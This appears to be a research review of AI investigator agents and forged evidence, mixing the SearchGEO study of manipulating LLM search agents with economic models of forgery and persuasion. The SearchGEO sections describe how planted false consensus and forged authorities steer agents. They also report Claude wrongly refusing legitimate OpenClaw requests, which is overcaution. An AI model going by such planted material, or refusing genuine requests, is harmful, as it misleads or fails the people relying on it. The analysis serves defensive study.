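In all of these tests, the agents stopped too soon or searched too long without anyone trying to mislead them. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) added an adversary in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. Their test, SearchGEO, contains 44 requests for a recommendation, divided equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. One is about supplements for type 2 diabetes. The attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular product, service or strategy.

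Each of 13 models handled every request once with real search results and six times with different kinds of planted material, for 308 cases per model. The planted pages replaced one or three of the ten results from the agent's first search. Later searches on other topics returned only real results. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's option, even with a caveat such as advice to consult a professional. No model recommended the attacker's option when all the search results were real, so the planted material explains the successes.

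Across the 264 manipulated cases per model, the attacker's success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. The kind of manipulation mattered even more than the model. The last column of the table below gives a rough equivalent in an application.

| What the attacker planted | Average success | Success against Gemini 3 Flash | Equivalent in an application |
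|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% | Hidden text telling the investigator to approve |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% | Hidden text stating that somebody has verified the income |
| A search summary that the page doesn't support | 1.2% | 2.3% | A covering letter that claims more than its attachments show |
| One forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% | A report from an invented accountancy firm |
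| False consensus among three sources | 24.8% | 72.7% | Three references that the applicant wrote |
| A forged authority that two other sources cite | 37.2% | 65.9% | An invented accountant's report that two references rely on |

Hidden instructions almost always failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions in the material they read. False evidence contains no instructions, so the model can reach the attacker's conclusion through what looks like ordinary reasoning. Defences against hidden instructions (prompt injection) therefore do little to stop an applicant who forges documents.

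Of the attacks that used a forged authority and supporting citations but failed by this measure, 15.0% still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's option, though the agent didn't recommend it. That would matter for an agent like the one the IRS is piloting, which summarises a case for an employee, because the summary could favour the applicant even if the agent never recommended approval.

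SearchGEO's success rates may be too high or too low for investigations. SearchGEO guarantees that the agent sees the planted pages. A real attacker on the web can't guarantee that, but an applicant who uploads documents to a case file can count on the investigator receiving them. The attackers in SearchGEO also used fixed texts, whereas a persistent applicant could revise a rejected application and try again. But an agency can consult tax and bank records that the applicant doesn't control, and those may contradict forged documents.

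### Why three sources persuade more than one

Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted sources in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. With false consensus, the attacker succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Success rose similarly with citation chains. Copies of a single source had no such effect, and the position of the planted pages in the search results made no significant difference. The model apparently discounted exact copies, but not different-looking pages that might have the same author.

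A stopping rule that treats confirmations as independent has the same weakness. Suppose every fraudulent applicant in the running example can plant three sources that agree. All three results come back clean for every fraudulent applicant, but for only 0.9³, or 73%, of honest ones. Three clean results should therefore raise the probability of fraud from 20% to 25.5%, but an investigator that doesn't know about the planting still calculates a probability of 4.1% and approves the application.

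Telling the agent to seek confirmation doesn't solve this, apparently because planted sources can pass as independent ones. The researchers tested a defensive prompt that required two or three independent sources for any claim and warned that web content might be hostile. The prompt is worth having, since it cut the attacker's overall success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash the rate fell only from 31.4% to 24.6%. Against that model, false consensus still succeeded in 54.5% of cases and the citation chain in 68.2%, slightly more than without the prompt.

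Chen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where each claim came from and checking whether sources depend on one another. An investigator could also limit the weight it gives any one source, but it would first have to work out which documents come from the same source.

Asking the agent to review its own work also looks like a weak check. After successful attacks on technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini, which rated the same answers without knowing about the attack, gave them 0.30. A separate reviewer therefore seems preferable, though the comparison covers only one of the four subjects.

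### Robust models and honest applicants

In the main test, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini, but the two models seem to have resisted them differently. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. That works for well-known password managers but would not help with an individual applicant, about whom the model has probably learned nothing.

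A smaller experiment supports this worry. The researchers asked AI models to recommend skills, or add-ons, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. In ten scenarios they planted three sources that endorsed an invented skill. GPT-5.4-mini and the newer GPT-5.5 recommended it all ten times and gave the command to install it, while Claude rejected it every time.

Claude also performed badly in the ten clean scenarios, where nobody had planted anything. It gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten. So across the planted and clean scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill as readily as it gave advice about real ones, while Claude rejected both. If an investigator refuses honest and fraudulent applicants at the same rate, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't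 help the agency distinguish them.

This failure may be narrow, since Claude made no false rejections in a few checks on another AI assistant and on ordinary developer tools. Its false rejections on OpenClaw disappeared when the tasks only involved reading information, although most of its answers were still unhelpful. But an agency that chose a model solely for its resistance to attack would not notice such a problem, so it should also measure how often the model refuses genuine applicants, especially those with few independent records, such as new businesses.

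The surrounding software matters too. Chen and colleagues ran three of the models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up. The success rate of a single forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1% for Gemini 3 Flash but fell for the other two. They didn't establish why. An agency therefore has to test a model in the system it will use.

### Does planted evidence shorten the search?

SearchGEO shows that planted evidence changes what agents recommend, but neither it nor the other studies here test whether such evidence makes agents stop searching sooner. Chen and colleagues ran each request with and without planted material, so their records could provide a comparison, but the search counts they report combine both conditions.

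Several models usually searched only once, which left little search to shorten. GPT-5.4-mini made a second search in only 19% of cases, MiniMax-M2.7 in 22% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. In the manipulated cases, the first search always returned the planted pages, so these models usually decided from one page of results that the attacker had partly written. Inside OpenClaw, some agents often didn't search at all unless the request told them to. Without that instruction, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in 0.3%.

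More searching didn't guarantee safety, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case, the most of any model, and the attacker still succeeded in 9.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3, and the attacker never succeeded against it. How an agent handles suspicious evidence seems to matter at least as much as how long it searches.

A direct test would give an agent the same fraudulent file with and without the planted documents, and keep the damaging record available in both versions. Researchers would record how many checks the agent made, whether it opened that record and what it decided. If it opened the record less often when the planted documents were present, those documents would have caused it to stop too soon. If it opened the record and approved anyway, it would have weighed the evidence badly, and a longer search would not help. The test should use current models,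 because all 13 in SearchGEO were available by May 2026 and developers have since released stronger ones.

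## What happens when the investigator expects some evidence to be forged?

An agency that knows some applicants forge documents can build an AI investigator that takes forgery into account. Applicants will then adapt, and the investigator must anticipate how. The running example showed that when forging is costly, any equilibrium includes some forging but not universal forging. It did not show when in a search a forger would act or how long the investigator should keep looking.

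*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) answers both questions for searches that depend on a single decisive piece of evidence. Its examples include a prosecutor waiting for the police to find direct evidence and an investor waiting for a start-up's prototype. A grant application is similar to the investor's case.

### Waiting for one report

Suppose an applicant wants a grant to develop a device, and nobody, including the applicant, knows yet whether it will work. The investigator can approve or refuse at any time. Approval is the risky action, worth 100 to each side if the device works and nothing if it fails. Refusal is the safe action, worth 60 to the investigator, who can spend the money elsewhere, and 40 to the applicant. These numbers are invented to fit Boleslavsky's assumptions.

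The device has a 50% chance of working, so approving it without further evidence is worth 50 to each side. The investigator would therefore refuse, but the applicant would want approval. If both knew whether the device worked, they would agree.

A laboratory report will settle the matter, but nobody knows when it will come. Real reports arrive at a rate of 25% a month at first, and the rate falls by one percentage point each month. Each month of delay reduces the value of any outcome by about 5%. Some applicants can forge a favourable report at any moment, free of charge, and the investigator can't tell it from a real one. Applicants know whether they can forge, but the investigator knows only what share of them can. Once a report arrives, the investigator decides immediately.

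If forging were impossible, the investigator would weigh the loss from waiting against the chance of a useful report. Waiting loses 5% of 60, or 3 a month. A report changes the decision only if it is favourable. Half of reports are, and each of those gains the investigator 40, so a report is worth 20 on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while reports arrive at a rate above 3/20, or 15% a month. The rate falls to 15% after ten months, so the investigator waits until then and refuses if no report has arrived. A report arrives within that time in 86% of cases. The same calculation for the applicant, whose default is approval, gives 12.5 months.

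### Why the last day unravels

If the investigator follows this plan and believes every report, a forger has no reason to act early, because forging tomorrow will work just as well. Waiting also gives the real report time to arrive, which the forger wants because he or she prefers a refusal to a grant for a device that fails. Every forger who is still waiting on the last day forges then, because there is no later chance.

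An investigator that expects forgery will ignore a favourable report on the last day. If 20% of applicants can forge, about 99% of the favourable reports that arrive that day are forgeries. Forgers would then have to act a day earlier, and the investigator would stop believing favourable reports from that day too. It would also refuse sooner, since it would have no reason to wait for reports it won't believe. Forgers would then act even earlier.

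This unravelling usually stops before it reaches the first day. If all forgers acted on the same day, an applicant who sent nothing that day would reveal that they can't forge. The investigator could then trust any later report and would want to keep searching. Forgers want to act just before the investigator stops, but the investigator doesn't want to stop just after they have acted. Each side therefore has to choose its moment at random to avoid being predictable.

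Boleslavsky proves that when forgers are not too common, there is exactly one equilibrium, with two deadlines. Before the soft deadline, nobody forges, and the investigator neither doubts a report nor gives up. Between the soft and hard deadlines, forgers forge at random times and the investigator refuses at random times. By the hard deadline, which is still month ten, every forger has acted, so the investigator refuses if nothing has arrived.

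With 20% forgers, the soft deadline in the example comes after 5.3 months. If no report arrives, the investigator has a 37% chance of refusing before month ten and otherwise refuses at month ten.

The investigator approves after every favourable report, even though it knows that some are forged. Favourable reports are least credible just after the soft deadline, well before the search must end. About half of them are forged at that point. A device with a forged report has a 50% chance of working, so a favourable report then implies a chance of about 76%. That is down from 100% before the deadline, but still above the 60% at which approval becomes the better decision. Reports then gradually become more credible again, because an applicant who has sent nothing for months probably can't forge.

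### What forging costs each side

Each side randomises between the deadlines only because it expects the same payoff from acting at any moment in that period. The investigator would do just as well to refuse at the soft deadline, and a forger would do just as well to forge then. On average, each therefore gets the same payoff as if the search had ended at the soft deadline with the decision it preferred, although the search often lasts longer. Both would have liked more time for the real report to arrive.

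The next table gives the investigator's expected payoff per application in the example. The last two columns show two of Boleslavsky's remedies.

| Applicants who can forge | Soft deadline (months) | Equilibrium | Investigator promises to believe every report | Applicant makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
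| 60% | 0.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 80% | None | 60.0 | 64.1 | 64.2 |

As forgers become more common, the soft deadline moves earlier. Once they make up more than 63% of applicants, the investigator does no better by searching than the 60 it gets by refusing everyone immediately. Boleslavsky shows that the search can lose all its value even when the two sides' payoffs differ only slightly, as long as they disagree about what to do without evidence.

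Forgery also hurts honest applicants. Among those who can't forge and whose device works, 86% get the grant if nobody can forge. With 40% forgers, 75% get it, because the investigator sometimes gives up before the real report arrives. None get it if forgers are so common that the investigator refuses everyone. Forgers also do worse as their numbers grow, since the earlier soft deadline leaves less time for the real report.

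### Promising to believe forgeries

One remedy is for the investigator to commit to the naive plan of searching for ten months and approving after any favourable report, even one that arrives on the last day. Forgers then have no reason to hurry, so they wait, and real reports settle 86% of cases before anyone forges. The investigator approves some applications on reports it knows to be forged, and loses 10 each time compared with refusing. But with 40% forgers this happens in only about 5% of cases, and the expected payoff rises from 63.4 to 64.4. Boleslavsky proves that the commitment always raises the expected payoff when there are too few forgers to cause the collapse, and it can also do so when there are more.

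Another remedy is to let the applicant decide. The applicant waits 12.5 months for the report and takes the grant if none arrives. For the investigator, this search is too long and the default is wrong, but no applicant has a reason to forge evidence. In the example, this remedy beats the equilibrium when at least about a quarter of applicants can forge.

The mildest remedy is to give the decision to an intermediary whose interests are slightly closer to the applicant's. Boleslavsky compares this to a grand jury that cares a little less than the prosecutor about the cost of a trial. With 40% forgers, if the intermediary values a refusal at 58 instead of 60, the soft deadline moves from 2.9 to 5.0 months and the agency's payoff rises from 63.4 to about 64.0. An agency could do the same by programming its AI investigator to value refusals slightly less than the agency does, provided applicants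 know about it.

These remedies work only because the forger also wants to know the truth. An applicant who has invented a business already knows what the real evidence will show, and would forge a report on the first day if the investigator promised to believe every report. Boleslavsky leaves open the case in which the applicant wants a shorter search than the investigator does, but he describes a related model, written with Curtis Taylor, in which the agent cheats to collect a reward sooner. In that model, the agent forges early, the principal rejects some of the projects it receives, and the late phase is free of distortion. So when applicants know their business is fake, early favourable evidence is probably the most suspect, and promising to believe every report would be a mistake.

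### When evidence arrives continuously

Often no single document decides a case, and the investigator watches a record build up, such as a licence holder's regular returns. Cetemen and Margaria (2024), in *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options*, analyse this situation. The applicant knows the truth and can push the record in a favourable direction at a cost. The investigator runs a continuous version of Wald's sequential test and decides when it is sufficiently sure. If the record counts discrepancies, then over a short time $dt$ it changes by

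$dX_t = m(\text{type}, a_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dZ_t$

where $m$ is the average rate of discrepancies, which depends on the applicant's type and effort $a_t$, and the last term is random noise of size $\sigma$.

Let $p$ be the probability of fraud. Let $m_F$ and $m_H$ be the rates that the investigator expects from fraudulent and honest applicants, given the effort it expects each to make. The average expected rate is $\bar m = p\,m_F + (1-p)\,m_H$, and the probability of fraud changes by

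$dp_t = p_t(1-p_t)\,\dfrac{m_F - m_H}{\sigma}\cdot\dfrac{dX_t - \bar m\,dt}{\sigma}$

The last fraction is the surprise, the difference between the discrepancies that appeared and those the investigator expected. Everything before it determines how strongly the investigator reacts to a surprise, and so how fast it learns.

Suppose the investigator expects 4.0 discrepancies a day from honest applicants and 4.2 from fraudulent ones, the noise is 2, and the probability of fraud is 20%. Each discrepancy below the expected number then lowers that probability by 0.8 percentage points. An applicant who secretly removes one discrepancy gets this reduction but can't make it larger, because its size depends on the difference the investigator expects between the two types, and the investigator doesn't see the extra effort. A hidden deviation therefore changes the evidence but not how fast the investigator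 learns from it.

Gaming that the investigator expects does change how fast the probability moves. If the investigator expects both types to work harder on their records and the difference between them to grow to 0.4 as a result, each surprise moves the probability by 1.6 points.

Cetemen and Margaria give conditions under which honest and fraudulent applicants both always make more effort than they would if no decision depended on the record. Fraudulent applicants do so to pass as honest, and honest ones do so to distinguish themselves from the fraudulent. If either type stopped making the extra effort, the investigator would read the worse record as a sign of fraud.

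Their main application is a company that watches prices to decide whether to enter a market. A company already in that market may cut prices to make demand look weak. They also quote a recollection of Procter & Gamble testing a bleach in Portland, Maine, in the 1980s. Clorox responded by giving every household in the city a free gallon of its own bleach, which must have made the test a poor guide to normal demand.

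### Patience and rising standards

The outcome depends heavily on how patient each side is. A very patient applicant, whether honest or fraudulent, games as hard as possible. The investigator still learns, because honest and fraudulent applicants produce different records even when both make the maximum effort.

If the investigator is very patient and the applicant is not, the investigator waits until it is almost certain. Influencing it would then take so long that neither type of applicant tries. When both sides grow patient at similar rates, the investigator again waits for near certainty, but applicants game at full effort the whole time. The investigator's decisions are almost always right, but the expected wait grows without limit. An AI investigator that costs little to run can wait this long, but an honest applicant who needs the money can't.

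Gaming can also hurt the applicants who do it. In Cetemen and Margaria's second application, an employer watches complaints about a worker and decides when to promote. Effort reduces complaints more for able workers than for less able ones, so the record becomes more informative when everyone works harder. The employer then demands stronger evidence before promoting anyone.

The same reasoning applies to the running example if the investigator can only approve or keep searching. Out of 100 applicants, 20 are fraudulent. If the investigator approves when the probability of fraud falls to 4%, all 80 honest applicants eventually get through, along with 3.3 fraudulent ones, who make up 4% of those approved. If better evidence leads the investigator to wait for 2%, only 1.6 fraudulent applicants get through. The extra effort is therefore a burden on the fraudulent applicants and roughly halves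 their chances of approval.

Cetemen and Margaria prove that a patient enough worker who doesn't yet know their own ability would do better on average if gaming were impossible. But a worker can't avoid the problem by being the only one to stop, because the employer would still expect the effort. The result also requires that effort make the two types easier to distinguish. In the market-entry case, heavy overproduction can make strong and weak demand look more alike, so the potential entrant learns more slowly.

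### Good results just before the decision

Some applicants would rather delay the decision than hurry it. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models this motive using a start-up that keeps its funding until the investor withdraws. A viable start-up performs well on its own, but an unviable one can pay to boost its figures until they look just as good.

The investor withdraws once the probability that the start-up is unviable passes a threshold, which is about 57% in the numerical example. A sufficiently patient unviable start-up begins boosting when the probability reaches about 20%, boosts most at the threshold, and gives up at about 63%. Boosting has little benefit when the probability is so low that the funding is safe anyway, or so high that the funding is probably lost.

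As suspicion grows, expected performance therefore first falls and then rises to a peak just as the investor is about to withdraw. Ekmekci and colleagues compare this pattern with famous corporate failures. Luckin Coffee reported a 470% rise in items sold within a year, and its share price fell by 75% after it admitted to fabricating sales. Theranos claimed annual revenue of $100 million when it was actually $100,000. The cases fit the pattern, but the researchers chose them because the companies had failed, so the cases don't show how often strong results precede a collapse.

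Under this result, a sudden improvement in a doubtful file is a warning sign if the applicant benefits from delay. Applicants who want a quick approval may behave similarly, since in one of Cetemen and Margaria's numerical examples gaming also increases as the unwelcome decision approaches. But an honest licence holder who receives a warning will probably tidy up their records too.

Ekmekci and colleagues also find that clearer evidence can hurt the investor. If the figures contained almost no noise, the investor would immediately spot an unviable start-up that didn't boost them. When the investor can also act quickly, such a start-up boosts them almost all the time, and the investor does no better than with no figures. Some noise, or a delay in the investor's decisions, weakens the incentive to boost and can leave the investor better informed.

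When both sides are very patient, the investor again learns nothing useful, whereas the decision-maker in Cetemen and Margaria's model makes nearly perfect decisions. The results differ because an unviable start-up can copy a viable one exactly, and the viable one can do nothing to stand out. In Cetemen and Margaria's model, honest applicants can boost their records too, and a fraudulent applicant who makes the same effort still looks different. For an agency, evidence that a fraudulent applicant can't fully copy may therefore matter more than patience or precision.

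An applicant may also start out sound and deteriorate later. *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing* (Budkuley and Choudhari, 2026) gives the example of a fund that wants to delay a rating agency's discovery that an asset has failed. The fund decides in advance how its reports will depend on the truth, and the agency knows this rule, so the fund exploits the agency's threshold without forging anything. Suppose the agency issues a downgrade when the probability of failure reaches 30%, and the probability is now 40%. The fund could design a report that lowers the probability to just under 30% in six cases out of seven and raises it to 100% in the seventh. The average is still 40%, but the agency now acts in only one case out of seven. Budkuley and Choudhari argue that the agency's own checks limit what the fund can achieve.

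### When forging shortens the search and when it lengthens it

In the models so far, the investigator mostly takes the available evidence as given. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, let it choose how intensively to test and whether to look for proof of honesty or proof of fraud. A fraudulent applicant can imitate an honest one at a cost. If the test is too intensive, imitation becomes worthwhile and the results mean nothing. The investigator must therefore keep

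pass rate × gain from passing + fail rate × loss from failing ≤ cost of imitation

where the rates describe how quickly the test would produce each result and the gain and loss are the applicant's. The threat of gaming thus slows the search even if nobody games.

If imitation costs little and keeping the case open costs a lot, the investigator does best to decide immediately and accept some errors. Suppose the investigator gains 1 from a right approval and loses 1 from a wrong one, and the applicant values approval at 1 and refusal at −1. Testing is worthwhile only if imitation costs more than four times as much as the investigation over the same period. AI may reduce both costs, so its effect depends on which falls further.

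When testing is worthwhile, the investigator decides correctly but slowly, and the choice of test determines who waits longer. Looking for proof of honesty identifies honest applicants sooner and leaves fraudulent ones waiting, while looking for proof of fraud does the opposite. When imitating an honest applicant is hard and investigating is easy, the investigator looks for proof of fraud in the more suspicious cases, so honest applicants who look suspicious wait longer than fraudulent applicants who look equally suspicious.

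The table compares the main models.

| Model | What the applicant wants | Effect on the search | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boleslavsky | Approval, ideally after real news | Shorter, because forged news ends it and fear of forgery brings early refusals | The investigator, honest applicants and forgers |
| Cetemen and Margaria, promotion | Promotion | Faster learning but a higher standard, so either is possible | Patient workers on average, especially the less able |
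| Ekmekci and colleagues | Delay | Usually longer, because boosting hides the truth | The investor |
| Cetemen and Dilmé | Approval | Slower tests, or none at all | Whoever waits longest, or those wrongly refused |

An investigator can also respond to gaming by searching longer after results that favour the applicant. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) models a decision-maker who can get costly information only through an agent with different interests, as in testing for organ transplants. If the agent could otherwise manipulate the process, the best policy is more likely to request further evidence when earlier reports favour the outcome the agent wants. The rule in the running example does the opposite by stopping after three clean results. However, the evidence in the model is verifiable, so requesting more would help less against an applicant who can forge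 every document.

### When nobody knows how common forging is

Boleslavsky's model assumes that the investigator knows exactly what share of applicants can forge, and the other models assume that it knows how common bad applicants are and what gaming costs them. Real agencies rarely have this information. For example, the inspectors who warned about AI-made documents gave no count of cases.

In the grant example, underestimating the share of applicants who can forge can raise the investigator's expected payoff. Suppose 60% can forge, but the investigator believes only 20% can, and the forgers know this. They then wait at least until the soft deadline for 20%, which is 5.3 months. The investigator's expected payoff is at least 62.9, compared with 60.8 if it knew the true share. The mistake has a similar but weaker effect than a promise to believe every report.

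Overestimating how many can forge is worse. If only 20% can forge but the investigator believes 70% can, it may refuse everyone immediately and get 60 instead of 64.4. It also collects no reports, so it never finds evidence that would correct its belief.

Which of the two mistakes is worse depends on the forgers' interest in the truth. In the running example, where fraudulent applicants benefit from any approval, forging that the investigator didn't know about roughly doubled its expected cost. Underestimating forgery is therefore more dangerous for an agency facing deliberate fraud.

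An agency could estimate the true share of forgers partly from when documents arrive. In the grant example with 20% forgers, favourable reports arrive at about 10% a month just before the soft deadline and 19% just after it. An agency with thousands of files could look for such a jump. But honest applicants also send documents when a deadline approaches, so the jump would exaggerate the amount of forging. Checking a random sample of approved files against records that applicants don't control would give a better estimate.

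Even a correct estimate helps only if the investigator uses it properly. In all of these models, the investigator discounts each piece of evidence by the right amount, but language-model agents may not. In the SearchGEO tests, for example, the prompt that warned of hostile content helped Gemini 3 Flash only a little. Developers could instead calculate the discount in ordinary code, but they would still need a language model to identify which documents the applicant could have forged.

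## Can an applicant steer the decision with true evidence alone?

Even if an agency could spot every forgery, applicants could still choose which tests to pay for, when to stop testing and which results to send. These choices can win approvals that the agency would regret.

Suppose a company wants a licence for a new device. Nobody, including the company, knows yet whether the device is safe, but 20% of such devices are unsafe. As in the running example, approving a bad application loses the agency 100 and refusing a good one loses 20, so the agency approves a device if the chance that it is unsafe is at most one in six. It would refuse an untested device, because that chance is one in five. The company therefore runs trials, publishes every result, and applies as soon as the chance falls to one in six. If trials cost nothing and each changes the chance only slightly, the company can continue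 until it either reaches that point or knows that the device is unsafe. Out of 100 such devices, the agency then approves 96, including 16 of the 20 unsafe ones.

The company hid nothing, and the agency drew the right conclusion from every result. The trials were still worth nothing to the agency, because the company stopped them when the agency was only just convinced. The agency lost 1,600 by approving the 16 unsafe devices, the same amount it would have lost by refusing all 80 safe ones.

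### Who controls the research

Real trials cost money and delay the decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds both to the model. The applicant pays for the research and gains a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the product is good. The agency sees every result and decides whether to approve. The benchmark is Wald's single decision-maker, who pays for the research, makes the decision and receives both sides' payoffs.

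Splitting this job between an applicant and an agency moves both of Wald's thresholds. The applicant always decides when to abandon the research, but control over approval can be arranged in three ways. The applicant may have the authority to make a single request, which the agency must approve or reject without asking for more research. If neither side can commit, the agency can withhold approval until the applicant does more research. In the third arrangement, the agency commits to an approval standard before the research starts.

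The table shows solutions to Henry and Ottaviani's equations for the device, using invented numbers. Approval is worth 10 to the company, research costs it 0.5 a month, and each month of delay reduces the value of every payoff by about 5%. A typical month's results multiply or divide the odds that the device is safe by up to about 1.8.

| Who has the power | Probability of an unsafe device at approval | Probability at which research ends without approval | Devices approved | Combined payoff |
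|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's single decision-maker | 9% | 75% | 83% | 11.1 |
| The company has authority | 17% | 71% | 94% | 8.4 |
| The agency commits to a standard | 5% | 51% | 68% | 10.0 |
| Neither side commits | 4% | 46% | 62% | 9.0 |

A company with authority applies as soon as the agency is indifferent, so the agency again gains nothing. An agency that can hold out waits for 4%, because it doesn't pay for the research. But the company then has less chance of success, so it gives up sooner, and more than half of the devices it abandons are safe.

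An agency that can commit to a standard does better by promising a slightly easier one, which persuades the company to continue after bad results. The agency's payoff rises from 6.9 to 7.1, and the company's from 2.1 to 2.9. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides always prefer this commitment to having none.

They also prove that if research is expensive enough, the combined payoff to the applicant and the agency is higher when the applicant has authority than when the agency commits. An agency that ignores the applicant's costs and benefits tends to set too strict a standard, so applicants abandon too many good products. In the example, commitment gives the higher combined payoff when research costs 0.5 a month, but at 1.5 a month authority gives 7.6 and commitment 6.8.

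This comparison counts the applicant's gain from approval in full, even when the product is bad. That may be reasonable for a drug company that doesn't know whether its drug works. But an agency that pays refunds or benefits would not count what a fraudster gains, so it has much less reason to give applicants authority.

Henry and Ottaviani find all three arrangements in the history of US drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs using evidence from their makers, but it could not demand more research. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence. In 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, Congress amended the law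 to let the FDA set standards in advance.

### A standard that changes with the results

Henry and Ottaviani's agency commits to one fixed standard. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) looks for the best rule of any kind when the applicant can quit at any time. That rule starts with a fixed standard. If bad results bring the applicant close to quitting, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the research going. The regulator never raises it again, and lets the applicant quit once the evidence is bad enough.

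Longer trials should therefore lead to more wrongful approvals, because the regulator has lowered its standard in many of them. In an earlier version of the paper, McClellan (2017) reported this pattern in FDA decisions. Lowering the standard after bad results makes sense only because the regulator depends on the applicant for evidence. It would be a strange way to investigate fraud, because an agency that can open bank records itself has no need to encourage the applicant.

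The best rule can change if the applicant has private information about the product. The regulator may then offer a fast track, with a low standard at first, to applicants who say they are confident. If the results fall to a set level, the applicant leaves the fast track and faces a higher standard. Applicants with private doubts expect to lose the fast track more often, so the threat can stop them from pretending to be confident.

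For example, suppose 20% of applicants are fraudulent. On the fast track, the agency approves an applicant when the probability of fraud falls to 10%, but it imposes a much stricter standard if the probability first rises to 40%. If the evidence moves the probability in small steps, 75% of honest applicants get approved before the probability reaches 40%, compared with 33% of fraudulent ones. Whether fraudulent applicants avoid the fast track depends on how they would do under the ordinary standard.

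### Blurred evidence and impatient listeners

The company might also try to blur its results. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) model a sender who can add random noise to a stream of evidence and choose when to stop it. The sender wants the receiver's belief to cross a threshold, and each further day of delay hurts the sender at least as much as the last.

They prove that the sender does best to add no noise. Noise makes the receiver react less to each result, so reaching the threshold takes longer. The sender gains nothing from it, because clear evidence could produce the same final beliefs sooner. The result also holds if the sender can revise the plan along the way, or if the receiver can end the process first.

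However, even a perfectly transparent sender chooses when to stop. If the company loses almost nothing by delaying, nearly all of the 16 unsafe devices still get approved. The theorem also assumes that the receiver knows how the sender produces the evidence and can discount it accordingly, so it does not cover an applicant who secretly drops the bad results.

The agency may also refuse to wait. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) studies a sender and a listener who must both put in effort for as long as the research continues. Neither can commit to anything, and the listener can decide at any time. If the agency expects the company to stop at one in six, the trials are worth nothing to the agency and following them takes effort, so it refuses immediately. The company has no reason to plan a long series of trials for an agency that won't wait, so it seeks the quickest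 result that would just convince the agency, as the agency expected. Che and colleagues prove that this immediate refusal is always a possible equilibrium, however little effort listening takes.

Other equilibria exist when listening costs little. If the agency expects the trials to continue until the probability has fallen to 10%, the trials are worth about 7.1 to it, so it will follow them if doing so costs less than that. The company would gain nothing by pausing at one in six, because the agency would expect the trials to resume and would keep waiting. As the costs shrink, such expectations can support any outcome from the least informative persuasion to almost complete disclosure.

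Henry and Ottaviani get a single outcome instead, partly because their applicant can't pause without abandoning the project. Most applicants for a benefit or licence can pause, so the outcome can depend on what they expect the investigator to do. If they know an AI investigator approves as soon as a file is barely sufficient, they have little reason to send more.

### Five accountants and one clean report

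In all of these models, the agency knows what research the applicant has done, but in practice it often doesn't. Suppose the agency asks for an accountant's review, which 90% of honest applicants and 50% of fraudulent ones pass. If the applicant has had only one review, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and lowers the probability of fraud from 20% to 12.2%.

Now suppose that applicants can try up to five accountants and submit one clean report. If the accountants' verdicts are independent, a fraudulent applicant fails all five reviews with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and so has a clean report to submit 96.9% of the time. An honest applicant almost always has one. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is therefore about 1/0.969, or 1.03, and the report lowers the probability of fraud only from 20% to 19.5%.

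The report is genuine, the accountant did the work, and a call to the accountant's office would confirm both. But if the agency assumes the report came from a single review and approves on that basis, it will approve about 19 of every 20 fraudulent applicants. Over 100 applicants, it would lose about 1,940, compared with 1,600 if it refused everyone.

Requiring three clean reports doesn't solve the problem if applicants can keep trying. A fraudulent applicant needs six reviews on average to collect three clean ones, and an honest applicant needs 3.3. The requirement only makes fraudulent applicants go through nearly twice as many reviews as honest ones, and many of them would gladly do that for a large refund.

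*The face value of arguments with and without manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2021) analyses this kind of private testing. The face value of a result is the weight it would deserve if it were honest and came from the only test the sender had run. In the model, the sender tests repeatedly, hides the failures and stops at the first success. The receiver can work out this plan but not how many tests the sender ran, because that depends on luck. For example, among fraudulent applicants who would try up to five accountants, half succeed with the first and stop there.

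A stricter test could lead fraudulent applicants to forge a report instead of repeating reviews. If only 10% of them passed each review, they would need ten attempts on average instead of two, so a forged report that costs as much as five reviews would become the cheaper choice. Felgenhauer and Xu also let the sender manufacture a result at a fixed cost, and they prove that the best standard for evidence that people can manipulate is never higher than for evidence they can't. They apply this to a proposal by 72 researchers to lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.005, which would make lucky findings rarer but might also lead some scientists to fabricate their data.

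### How well do people allow for selection?

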